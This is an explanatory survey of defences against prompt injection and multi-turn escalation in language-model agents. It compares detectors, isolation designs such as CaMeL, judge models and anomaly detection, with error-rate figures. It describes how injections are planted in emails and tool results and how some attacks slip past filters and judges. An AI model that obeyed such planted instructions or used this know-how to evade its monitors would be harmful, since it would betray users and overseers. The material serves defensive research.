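# Screening language model conversations for prompt injection and gradual escalation with a second model or anomaly detector

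## The two kinds of attack and the parts of a screening pipeline

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Companies deploy these models as chatbots and increasingly as agents, which are programs in which the model also calls tools (such as a mailbox, a browser or a command line) and reads what they return. This exposes the models to two kinds of attack. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or an email, hoping that someone else's assistant will follow them. In gradual escalation, a user leads the model through a series of mild requests to something it would have refused on the first turn. Many companies therefore place a detector beside the main model, the one doing the user's task. The detector may be a second language model, a small classifier or a statistical test. It scores text, actions or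 conversations and flags those that look like an attack.

### Why reading turns into obeying

Databases once had a similar problem. Careless programs pasted a visitor's text into a command written in SQL, the standard query language, and the database ran any commands the text contained. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the visitor's text separately so that the database can never treat it as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because they only predict the next token and don't distinguish instructions from data.

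*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same point as a formula. An application has a trusted prompt *p* and receives data *d*, and the model computes *F*(*p* ‖ *d*), where ‖ means joining the two strings end to end. An outsider can write an instruction into *d*, and the model does not separate *d* from *p* afterwards. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) explains that every token in the input passes through the same attention mechanism, the part of the network that weighs tokens against one another, so a sentence from a stranger's document can influence the output as much as a sentence from the user.

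Developers use tags to separate the operator's standing instructions, the user's words and the results of tools in a chat model's input, and they train the model to rank these by authority. This helps up to a point. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured the internal activations of several models and found that the models identify who is speaking mostly by how the text is written, whatever tag surrounds it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats role labels and delimiters as good engineering practice but not as a hard security boundary. Whether a future design will create such a boundary is an open question. LLMON attempts this by training the model to carry out only the instruction blocks that an explicit call names.

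### Injection, jailbreak and the slow burn

Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input to make it act against the wishes of its user or operator. In the direct form, the instructions are in the user's own message, as when a visitor tells a furniture shop's chatbot to forget the shop's rules and write limericks. In the indirect form, they are in content the model fetches. For example, when a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages, a newsletter's footer might contain an instruction for any AI assistant to list that newsletter first. The user may never see this instruction. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that the attacker in such cases is a third party and the person harmed is often the user.

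A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get a model to produce what its safeguards forbid. Researchers differ on how to separate jailbreaks from injections. NIST groups jailbreaks and direct injections together as "direct prompting attacks", while Jacob and colleagues distinguish the two because an injection replaces the model's task and a jailbreak targets its safety training. They also exclude plain misinformation from their definition of injection. An email that gives the wrong time for a meeting misleads the assistant without instructing it, so a detector built to find instructions would not necessarily catch it.

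A slow-burn sequence is a series of messages or requests that each look harmless but together reach a harmful end. Within a single chat, a user might start by asking how swindlers talk for a crime novel, move by the fifth turn to a letter from one character to another, and at the eighth ask for a version addressed to a real person. NIST describes a published attack of this kind, Crescendo, which its inventors first ran by hand and which a second language model can now run automatically. A sequence can also be spread across separate chats. Somebody who wants to fake a company's invoice might ask for a page layout in one session, a payment clause in another and a polite reminder letter the day after. These are all common office requests, and none deserves a flag on its own.

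### One request, six places to look

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a venue's latest email, accept the date offered and add it to the user's calendar. The main model reads the request and calls the mailbox tool, and the email is added to the model's context as a tool result. The model then proposes an email reply and a calendar entry, which ordinary software executes, and responds to the user. The conversation may continue for another twenty turns, and the operator keeps a record of the account after the conversation ends. A detector can run at any of these points.

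| Position | What a detector there can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| User message | An open request for forbidden material, or an attempt to override the operator's rules | Anything in text the model has yet to fetch; where a patient user is heading |
| Tool result | Wording aimed at the model inside text the user only wanted read | Whether the main model will obey it |
| Proposed action | A step that the user's request does not account for | Harm that consists of words alone |
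| Model output | Forbidden material that the model has actually written | Damage that an earlier tool call has already done |
| Whole conversation | Drift from one turn to the next | What the same person asked in another session |
| Account history | Repeated near-misses, and pieces of one task scattered over days | A person who spreads the pieces over several accounts |

Few deployments screen at only one point. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a pipeline for the company's programming agent, which in this mode runs commands without asking the user to approve each one. One detector scans tool results and adds a warning to anything suspicious before the main model reads it. Another judges the riskier proposed actions before they run. If the agent hands part of a job to a subagent, a detector checks the handover in both directions, because inside the subagent the delegated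 instruction looks exactly like a request from the user. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and brings in a human.

The engineers had to decide where to place each detector and what it reads. They withhold tool results from the detector that judges actions so that planted text cannot reach it, and they withhold the main model's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade it to allow an action. This leaves the detector with less context. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the detector cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job or invented it.

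Published work gives account history less attention than the other positions. One small example is the tracker in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026), which lowers the flagging threshold for any source that repeatedly scores close to it. In an integration test, ten scans just under the detector's original threshold caused the software to block a later scan that scored even lower.

### Counting hits and misses

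Most detectors score each item and flag those that score above a threshold the operator picks. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 messages, 100 are attacks.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign messages | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that the detector flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. The miss rate, also called the false-negative rate, is the share of attacks it lets through, here 20 of 100, or 20%. Many papers instead report recall, which is one minus the miss rate, or 80% here. Precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks, here 80 of 179, or about 45%. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the detector flags, here 179 of 10,000, or about 1.8%. Raising the threshold moves items from the left column to the middle one in both rows, so false alarms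 fall and misses rise.

A false-positive rate of 1% still leaves more than half the flags wrong in this example, because benign messages outnumber attacks 99 to one. Precision depends on how common attacks are, so the two error rates alone aren't enough to calculate it. Anthropic reports that its full action-judging pipeline blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, a set it treats as benign, and missed 17% of real actions that overstepped what the user had authorised. Because the second figure comes from a separate collection of 52 actions, the two rates don't show what share of blocks in daily use are deserved. The pipeline missed about nine of those 52 actions, and with a sample that small the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

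### Two meanings of "dual model"

Every method described so far uses an extra model or test to judge the traffic. Engineers also use the term "dual LLM" for a different design, which keeps untrusted text away from the model that can act. Willison (2023) proposed this design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads emails and web pages and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them.

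When a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model issues a command to fetch the email, and the controller stores it as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2. Finally, the privileged model issues a command to display $VAR2, and the controller shows the summary to the user. Because the privileged model handles only the variable names and never the email's text, an instruction hidden in the email cannot reach it. Jacob and colleagues trace the idea to privilege separation in operating systems, where a parent process holds the sensitive privileges and its child processes can use them only through a narrow interface.

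In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) conceded that the pattern has a flaw. If a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes, the quarantined model has to extract the address. Text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead, so the document goes to the wrong person even though the plan hasn't changed.

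Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, built CaMeL (2025) to close it. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, tags every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these tags against a policy. For example, if the policy requires recipients to be known, an address from an untrusted file fails the check, and the system blocks the email or asks the user. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used test set of simulated office and banking tasks, with little effect on the agent's work.

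People who favour isolation tend to distrust detection. Willison calls catching 99% of known injections a failing grade in application security, since an attacker's whole job is to find the other 1%. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sees some value in a filter, because the attacker must fool two systems instead of one, but no guarantee of security. The filter may add less protection than this suggests, because NIST warns that a detector can fail on the same inputs as the model it guards. OpenAI, which handles plenty of live traffic, says in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that classifiers on incoming text usually miss fully developed attacks. The best of these attacks now resemble social engineering, and spotting one is about as hard as spotting a lie without the context.

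The 99% argument is strongest when an attacker can retry unnoticed and without penalty. David C, who also prefers hard limits to filters, notes that attackers will probably have to refine their attempts, and that a watchful operator can notice the failed tool calls.

The objection to isolation is that it restricts what an agent can do. Willison called his own pattern "pretty bad" to build and use. Jacob and colleagues give the example of an agent that fixes bugs in a code repository. It has to read the bug reports, which anyone can write, to know what to fix, and a privileged model that isn't allowed to read them can only guess. Their remedy lets the quarantined model pass back only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list, none of which can carry a command. A shopping agent, for instance, receives each product review as two scores. A dishonest reviewer can still raise a score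 but can't give the agent instructions.

In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the restriction with 60 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan after reading something, often a legitimate instruction such as a request to log in first. With each of the four models in the main comparison, CaMeL let no attack succeed but also completed no task. GPT-4o without any defence completed 53% of the tasks, and 38% of the attacks on it succeeded. CaMeL's failure to complete any task is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because every task needed replanning, which its fixed program rules out. Only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo need replanning, and CaMeL kept most of its usefulness there. Real workloads presumably need replanning more often than AgentDojo's tasks and less often than AgentDyn's.

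Detectors also did poorly in the same test. PIGuard, a small classifier built by some of the same researchers, cut GPT-4o's task completion to 10% because it mistook helpful instructions for hostile ones. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 didn't disrupt ordinary tasks, but it still let 27% of attacks succeed.

Isolation also does little against attacks by the user. The dual-LLM pattern is designed for trustworthy users, so it does not stop a user who escalates over eight turns or splits a task across a week.

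Some products now combine both approaches. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a browser agent in which one classifier checks every page for injections and a separate critic approves or vetoes each action. The critic is a judging model, but it reads only a description of the proposed action, not the page. Parker credits this design partly to the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL. Willison's view has also shifted slightly. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he accepts that Anthropic's detectors do better than asking tired humans to click "approve", and reports an outside evaluation in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models running in that mode. He would like more independent confirmation, and he still wants agents that have no access to anything an attacker could use to cause harm.

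## Choosing a second model to read incoming text for planted instructions

A detector that reads incoming text needs a working definition of an attack. Suppose a supplier emails an invoice and ends the message with "please forward this to accounts". This is an instruction from an outsider that an assistant with access to the mailbox could carry out, but it is also an ordinary office request. Detector designers classify such cases differently, which explains much of the disagreement between published error rates.

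### Small classifiers

The cheapest detectors to run are encoders, which are small language models that label a piece of text instead of continuing it. Most start from DeBERTa, an encoder that Microsoft released with open weights. The software splits the text into tokens, and the encoder computes a list of numbers for each token from all the tokens around it. A final layer reduces these to a score between 0 and 1. The threshold for flagging text is 0.5 unless the operator changes it. *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta's guide for developers, shows a sample run in which a greeting scores 0.001 and an order to ignore previous instructions scores 1.000. The detector normally receives only the incoming text, so it can't take the user's request into account.

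Developers train such a classifier on many thousands of texts labelled benign or malicious, and the labels determine what it treats as an attack. Meta's model card *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* defines a text as malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work. The first Prompt Guard had a separate "injection" label for text that a model might unintentionally follow as instructions, but Meta dropped it because it was too broad to be useful. Prompt Guard 2's training data combines web text and ordinary prompts with public collections of injections and jailbreaks, synthetic injections, and attacks from Meta's own testing of earlier versions.

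Meta also changed the training objective for Prompt Guard 2. A classifier trained only to put each example in the right class can become extremely confident about the benign texts it has seen, and the new objective penalises that confidence. On Meta's private test of direct jailbreaks, recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 21.2% for the first Prompt Guard to 97.5% for the 86-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2. The 22-million-parameter version reached 88.7%.

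Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes a model that detects prompt injections in English but not jailbreaks. The company advises against running it on system prompts (the operator's standing instructions) because it produces false positives on them. On 20,000 prompts from datasets outside its training data, it had a recall of 99.7% and a precision of 91.6%.

PIGuard is designed to reduce over-defence, in which a classifier flags harmless text because it contains words common in attacks. Attacks often contain the word "ignore", for example, so a classifier can learn to flag any sentence with that word, including a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning. Li and Liu (2024), who originally called the detector InjecGuard, trained a DeBERTa classifier on 61,089 benign texts and 15,666 injections, nearly all from public datasets. They then tested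 it on each token in its vocabulary separately. A single token can't be an attack, so each one it flagged revealed a bias. Li and Liu used GPT-4o-mini to write 1,000 harmless sentences around the flagged tokens, then retrained the classifier from scratch with these sentences included.

Retraining the model from scratch raised accuracy on benign sentences full of trigger words from 64% to 87%, and accuracy on attacks from 76% to 77%. Continuing to train the existing model on the new sentences brought accuracy on the trigger-word set to only 68%.

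All three detectors process at most 512 tokens at a time, which is a few hundred words. Meta recommends splitting longer text into segments and scanning them in parallel. Protect AI's sample code cuts the text off at the limit, so an operator who copies it leaves the rest of a long document unscreened. Splitting makes false alarms more likely for long documents if one flagged segment is enough to flag the whole document. With a false-positive rate of 1% per segment and independent errors, a harmless document of 20 segments would have about an 18% chance of being flagged (1 − 0.99²⁰). Errors within one document are probably correlated, which would lower this figure, but an operator should still measure false positives on whole documents.

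### What the training texts looked like

Much of what an agent reads is structured data rather than prose: tools return records, lists and confirmations, with field names and brackets around the values. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) replayed the correct tool calls from two simulated agent environments, AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulates customer service at a shop and an airline. No language model was involved, so the tool results were known to be harmless. Liu then planted published attacks in copies of these results and ran fifteen detectors on the originals and the altered copies.

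Prompt Guard 2 flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless results in both AgentDojo and τ-bench. Protect AI's detector flagged 30% in AgentDojo and 67% in τ-bench, although it flags only about 1% of ordinary emails. PIGuard gave a score of 1.00 to a bank's confirmation that a password had been updated. The layout of the results seems to cause some of these false positives. On a set that mixed harmless and injected results, removing the field names cut PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20% to 6.7% and barely changed how many attacks it caught.

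At a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard caught 95% of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions, but only 2% of those in AgentDojo. PIGuard's training set contained 1,116 examples from BIPIA. None used the test attacks, but they had the same format and came from the same generator.

The text surrounding an attack seems to matter more than the attack's wording. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. It caught 52% of the tool results that contained an attack from its training data and 56% of those that contained an unfamiliar one. The best detector in both environments, from Horizon-Labs, had none of these attacks in the training sources that Liu checked, but it was trained on instructions planted in documents and tool results. It caught 82% of the attacks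 in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench. Only these two detectors had training data open enough to audit, so the explanation is based on only two cases, though it fits the other results well. As a simple precaution, an operator can prefer a detector whose training texts resemble the agent's inputs.

### A general model as judge

A general language model can detect planted instructions without being trained for the task. The operator writes a prompt explaining what to look for, adds the suspect text and asks for a yes or a no. Unlike most small classifiers, the model can also read the user's request. Liu gave the request and one tool result to two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and asked whether the result tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. The score was the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the first token of the answer, so the operator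 could set a threshold as with any classifier.

At a 1% false-positive rate, these judges caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks in the two environments. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 69% and 58%, using a small fraction of the computation. The judges did worst on attacks their prompt didn't cover. The prompt was about actions, and on BIPIA the Qwen judge caught 61% of attacks that used code to do active harm but only 1% of those that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. Liu tried only one prompt, so a better one might close some of that gap, perhaps with more false alarms.

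Setting the threshold on the wrong kind of attack can also make a good judge miss attacks. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a judge built on Qwen2.5-7B missed 31% of direct attacks, fewer than any of the three encoders tested with it. At the same threshold, it missed 80.5% of indirect attacks that tried to hijack the model's task. Its scores separated those attacks from benign text, but they were so close together that a threshold chosen on direct attacks fell in the wrong place. The study also found that text addressed to the judge can raise its miss rate, because a judge follows instructions, whereas the same text made the encoders miss fewer attacks.

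*CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) aims to reduce a judge model's false alarms. One model argues that the text is an injection, another argues that it is harmless, and a third reads both arguments and gives the verdict. Wu and Maslowski compared this arrangement with a single judge, using three small models that run on a local computer.

| Model | Setup | Benign prompts flagged | Jailbreaks caught | Email injections caught |
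|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Single judge | 58% | 99% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 12B | CourtGuard | 52% | 65% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | Single judge | 13% | 60% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | CourtGuard | 12% | 34% | 15% |
| Phi-4-mini | Single judge | 5% | 48% | 17% |
| Phi-4-mini | CourtGuard | 3% | 32% | 26% |

With every model, the court reduced false alarms by a few percentage points but reduced the share of jailbreaks caught by 16 to 34 points. (A second table in the paper gives different recall figures for the same jailbreak set, but the single judge still catches more with every model.) Wu and Maslowski think that arguing both cases makes the judge consider the innocent reading. A simpler explanation is that the court makes the final model say "benign" more often overall, as a higher threshold would. Comparing the two setups at the same false-positive rate would settle this, but the paper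 reports only yes-or-no verdicts, which don't allow that comparison. The differences between models are at least as striking as the effect of the court. With prompts tuned on Gemma, a single judge caught 96% of the email injections on Gemma and 17% on Phi.

### A secret task as bait

Another design, known-answer detection, tests whether the suspect text stops a model from following a simple instruction, rather than asking the model to judge the text. The software generates a random key of, say, seven letters, tells a model to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows, and then appends the suspect text. If the key is missing from the reply, something in the text has diverted the model, and the detector flags the text.

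Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, tested known-answer detection and a plain judge using the same model, Mistral-7B, and the same harmless texts from seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation. The judge wrongly flagged 89% to 100% of the texts, depending on the task, while known-answer detection flagged 1% to 10%. Known-answer detection missed up to 21% of attacks that a program had optimised to take over the main model.

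A model that resists injection makes a poor bait, because it repeats the key and ignores the attack. DataSentinel therefore trains its detector to be easier to divert. Training alternates between two steps. A simulated attacker first searches for text that would take over the main model and still leave the key in the detector's reply. The trainers then adjust the detector to lose the key on the attacked text *x*ₐ and keep it on the clean text *x*. They do this by minimising

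−ℓ(*k*, *g*(*s* ‖ *x*ₐ)) + β ℓ(*k*, *g*(*s* ‖ *x*)),

where ℓ measures how far the reply is from the key and β sets how heavily false alarms count against misses. After three rounds, the detector flagged at most 1% of clean texts in any task and missed at most 7% of attacks in any combination of tasks.

The detector's design makes it hard to catch attacks that don't give the model a different task. If the user wants to know whether a review is positive and the attacker only wants the wrong answer to that question, the attacker can change the review's wording without adding an instruction. The detector missed 87% of the attacks when Liu and colleagues let an attacker adapt to it in this situation. The email with the wrong meeting time in the previous section is hard to detect for the same reason.

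### Conflict as the criterion

All these detectors can wrongly flag helpful instructions, as PIGuard did in AgentDyn. For instance, a grammar tool may advise a writing assistant to simplify long sentences. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that ignores every instruction in its tool results leaves authorised tasks unfinished.

*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an attack by comparing each text with the instruction that ranks above it. For a user's message this is the operator's system prompt, and for a tool result it is the user's request. Only a misaligned instruction, which tries to override the higher one, counts as an attack. A text may instead contain an aligned instruction, which is consistent with the higher one, or no relevant instruction. In one example, the operator tells a coding assistant to avoid infinite loops. A user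 who asks for a function and adds that it must not loop forever has given an aligned instruction, while a user who adds that infinite loops are fine has given a misaligned one.

AlignSentinel tells these apart by running the text and the higher instruction through an open language model and recording its attention weights. If the model has *L* layers with *H* attention heads each, every pairing of a token from the text with a token from the higher instruction yields a list of *L* × *H* weights. The simpler version of the detector averages these lists over all pairs and passes the result to a small neural network, which outputs a probability for each of the three classes. The better version processes each pair's list before averaging, which preserves local signs of conflict that averaging first would obscure. Tokens in misaligned text tend to have lower attention weights on the higher instruction.

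GPT-4o generated the benchmark for the comparison, which covers eight domains, including coding, shopping and messaging. The table shows averages across these domains for the better version of AlignSentinel and five earlier detectors. Two of the five, AttentionTracker and the classifier of Abdelnabi and colleagues, look inside the main model for signs that it has been diverted. The classifier that follows Chen and colleagues' recipe is a DeBERTa encoder.

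| Detector | FPR, direct | Miss rate, direct | FPR, indirect | Miss rate, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | under 1% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| AttentionTracker | 1% | 80% | 9% | 15% |
| DataSentinel | 49% | 49% | 14% | 16% |
| Abdelnabi and colleagues | 18% | 27% | 20% | 24% |
| Chen and colleagues | 13% | 17% | 1% | 5% |
| AlignSentinel | under 1% | under 1% | 0% | under 1% |

The low score in Prompt Guard 2's row is probably due mostly to Meta's definition of an attack. A user who writes that infinite loops are fine has broken the operator's rule, but Meta's definition makes the message benign because it doesn't explicitly try to override the rule. At false-positive rates of about 1% or less, the model's recall was 97.5% on Meta's jailbreaks, 69% on AgentDojo, 58% on τ-bench, 10% on BIPIA and 2% on these direct injections. It does best on explicit attacks, and would be almost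 useless to an operator worried about users who break the system prompt's rules without openly trying to override them.

DataSentinel errs in the opposite direction. Its designers meant it for external data, whereas a user's message is nearly always an instruction, so a model trained to be easily diverted will often fail to repeat the key when the request is harmless. Its false-positive rate on direct messages ranged from 18% in teaching to 66% in coding. In the indirect tests, half of the benign tool results contained a helpful instruction, so a detector that flagged every instruction would have a false-positive rate of 50%. DataSentinel's rate was 48% in entertainment and 46% in language tasks but 6% or below in the other six domains, so helpful instructions evidently divert it in some settings and hardly at all in others.

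The encoder built to Chen and colleagues' recipe gives the most evidence about the effect of training data. Jia and colleagues trained it on their own examples, with aligned instructions labelled as benign, whereas they apparently ran Prompt Guard 2 as Meta ships it. With those labels, an ordinary DeBERTa classifier missed only 5% of the indirect injections and raised almost no false alarms, even though it never saw the user's request. It did worse on direct injections. Reading the system prompt should help most there, because the same sentence can respect one system prompt and violate another.

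AlignSentinel's near-perfect results need some discounting because GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test examples, and Liu's audit of PIGuard shows how much that arrangement can inflate scores. On IHEval, a separate benchmark of conflicting instructions, the better version still did well using Qwen3-8B, with a false-positive rate of 3% and a miss rate of 4% on user messages. The third class also contributes less than the paper suggests. A two-class version using the same attention data had false-positive and miss rates of 4% or less in every domain, so most of the benefit seems to come from comparing the text with the higher-priority instruction.

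A screening model has to be trained to compare incoming text with the user's request. Liu gave the request to Sheltron, a small classifier with an input slot that can hold it, although Sheltron's makers don't document this use. On τ-bench, the share of harmless tool results that Sheltron flagged rose from 4% to 70%.

### The email to accounts

Suppose the supplier's email reaches an assistant whose user has asked it either to deal with the morning's invoices or only to summarise them. The verdicts below are inferred from how the detectors work and have not been tested.

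| Detector | User wants the invoices dealt with | User wants a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | Passes, because the email overrides nothing | Passes, for the same reason |
| Protect AI, PIGuard | Hard to predict; the layout around the sentence may matter more than its meaning | The same score, because the request is not an input |
| Judge that sees only the email | Depends on the prompt; likely to flag if told to look for any instruction | The same |
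| Judge that also sees the request | Probably passes | May flag, unless the prompt exempts ordinary requests between people |
| CourtGuard | More likely to pass than with a single judge | The same, because the request is not an input |
| Known-answer detection, DataSentinel | Flags if the sentence makes the model lose the key | The same |
| AlignSentinel | Passes as an aligned instruction | Could go either way |

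The summary case is hard to classify even for AlignSentinel. Forwarding the invoice would go beyond what the user asked, but the supplier was writing to a person and wasn't trying to change the assistant's task. Jia and colleagues treat advice to the user as aligned when it fits the request, as with a web page that suggests trying a coupon at checkout. A request to forward an invoice is a borderline case. If the software deletes flagged text, a false alarm does more harm than a warning would, because the user's summary then omits a real invoice. None of these detectors is designed to identify a forged invoice, because the wording would be the same.

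### Cost, delay, privacy and retraining

Small classifiers cost far less to run than the alternatives. Groq, a hosting company, charges $0.04 per million tokens for *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, so scanning a million full segments of 512 tokens would cost about $20. On an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, Meta measured 92 milliseconds per segment for this model and 19 for a smaller version. At this price and speed, it is practical to scan every tool result, even when an agent reads dozens in one task.

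Judges are slower. In Li and Liu's 2024 comparison, GPT-4o took 7.9 seconds per text and averaged 86% accuracy, while PIGuard took 15 milliseconds and averaged 83%. Current models and hardware have surely changed GPT-4o's time, but a judge still has to run a model with billions of parameters on each text, and CourtGuard does so three times. Wu and Maslowski put the delay for locally run judges at up to several seconds. Known-answer detection needs one query per text, which took 1.6 seconds with Mistral-7B on an older workstation graphics card, about a tenth of the time the main model needed for its task. A version of DataSentinel built on a one-billion-parameter model cut that to 0.7 seconds with nearly the same error rates.

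Privacy depends mostly on where the detector runs. A judge model hosted by another company receives every email it screens, which may rule it out for a hospital or a law firm. Wu and Maslowski designed CourtGuard for such users, but the open classifiers and DataSentinel can also run on the operator's own machines and need less hardware. AlignSentinel requires a model whose attention weights the operator can read. An operator whose main model is closed would have to run a second, open model to use it, and nobody has shown that a conflict visible in one model's attention predicts what a different model will do.

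A judge is the quickest to adapt to a new kind of attack, because the operator only has to edit its prompt. The CourtGuard results suggest that the edited prompt needs testing again on each model that will use it. Training DataSentinel took about three hours on one GPU, at a rental cost of $0.90, and its 500 training tasks came from a public dataset, so the operator doesn't have to collect attacks. Meta recommends fine-tuning Prompt Guard on the application's own data, which requires labelled examples but little computing. PIGuard's results suggest keeping the full training set, since adding corrections to a finished model achieved far less than retraining from scratch. AlignSentinel's final network is tiny and takes little computing to train, but its inputs come from the attention heads of one particular model, so the operator would have to retrain it whenever that model changes.

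## Using anomaly detection to notice that the model has been diverted

Most classifiers are trained on labelled attacks, and PIGuard's uneven results across benchmarks show how poorly that training can transfer. An anomaly detector can in principle be trained without any attack examples. It models normal traffic and scores each new item by how far it departs from normal. The item may be an email, the main model's internal state after processing the email, or the tool call that follows. The detector can therefore flag a completely new attack, as long as the attack changes something the detector measures.

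### Measuring distance from normal

The operator first collects benign traffic and describes each item with a few numbers. Software then fits a statistical model to these numbers, measures how far each new item lies from the benign average, and flags anything beyond a cut-off. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

*d*(*x*) = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)],

where *x* holds the new item's numbers, *μ* holds the benign averages, and *Σ* is the covariance matrix, which records how widely each number varies and how the numbers vary together. A departure counts for less in a direction in which benign traffic already varies a lot.

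An anomaly detector for a hypothetical office assistant could describe each session by the number of tool calls and the number of words the assistant reads. Benign sessions average 5 calls and 10,000 words, with standard deviations of 2 calls and 4,000 words. The correlation between the two measures is 0.8, because sessions with more calls usually involve more reading.

| Session | Tool calls | Thousand words read | Distance |
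|---|---|---|---|
| Long research task | 9 | 18 | 2.1 |
| Many actions after little reading | 9 | 2 | 6.3 |
| Ordinary task plus one email sent for an attacker | 6 | 12 | 0.5 |

The research task and the session with little reading are both two standard deviations from the average on each number, but only the second breaks the usual pattern. If benign sessions follow a two-dimensional normal distribution, 1% of them lie beyond a distance of 3.03, so a cut-off there flags only the session with little reading. Real traffic rarely fits a normal distribution that well, so it is safer to set the cut-off at the 99th percentile of scores on benign sessions that were not used to fit the detector.

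In the flagged session, an agent might be obeying a short planted instruction, or a user might have wanted nine files renamed. The session with the real attack is closer to the average than 87% of benign sessions. Benign traffic is enough to set the detector's false-positive rate, but measuring its miss rate requires testing it on attacks.

### Improbable text

An early anomaly score for language models was perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. In 2023 the best-known automated jailbreaks added a string of tokens that a program had optimised to prevent a refusal, and the strings were usually gibberish. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, filtered prompts by their average log perplexity,

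−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁),

where *n* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gives each token after the ones before it. They set the threshold at the highest value among a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so a harmful request in ordinary English passes by design. A second version scored the text in windows of ten tokens, which makes a short garbled passage in a long prompt easier to spot.

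On five open models, at most 1% of the garbled attacks got past either version of the filter. The two versions also flagged averages of 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed version flagged 16% with one model. Jain and colleagues thought that dropping one benign request in ten would be untenable, and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences instead.

Perplexity filters once seemed promising against attackers who adapt, because the optimisers of the time could rarely make a string both fluent and effective. Later attacks used a language model to write the text, which made fluency easy. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a perplexity filter on Gemini 2.0 against three automated attacks that produced mostly readable English. The attacks still succeeded 65%, 98% and nearly 100% of the time, although none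 had adapted to the filter.

Writing style has proved to be an equally fragile signal. Munirathinam built a detector that looks for a sudden change of style inside a document. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was a perfect 1.0 on a synthetic test set released with the detector, but zero on 50 newly generated business documents, 30 of which contained paraphrased injections.

### Attention that leaves the instruction

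A fluent injection may look normal but still change how the main model processes its input, and this change can be visible in the model's attention heads. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found that the last token of a prompt normally puts much of its attention on the user's instruction. During an attack, this attention moves to the planted instruction in certain heads, which they called the distraction effect.

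To find the heads that react, they had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and made a second copy of each with a simple injection at the end. They kept a head only if its average attention to the instruction on clean text, minus four standard deviations, exceeded its average on attacked text plus four standard deviations. In Llama 3 8B, about 0.3% of heads passed. The focus score is the average over the kept heads *H*,

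FS = (1/|*H*|) Σ₍ₗ,ₕ₎ Σᵢ αᵢˡ'ʰ,

where αᵢˡ'ʰ is the attention from the last token to token *i* of the instruction, in head *h* of layer *l*. The detector flags a text if the score falls below a threshold. The model computes these weights anyway, so the method needs no extra run.

On two collections of short prompts, Attention Tracker had an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign item, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It doesn't give the miss rate at a given threshold, and Hung and colleagues didn't report such error rates. In Jia and colleagues' AlignSentinel comparison, Attention Tracker caught most indirect injections but few direct ones.

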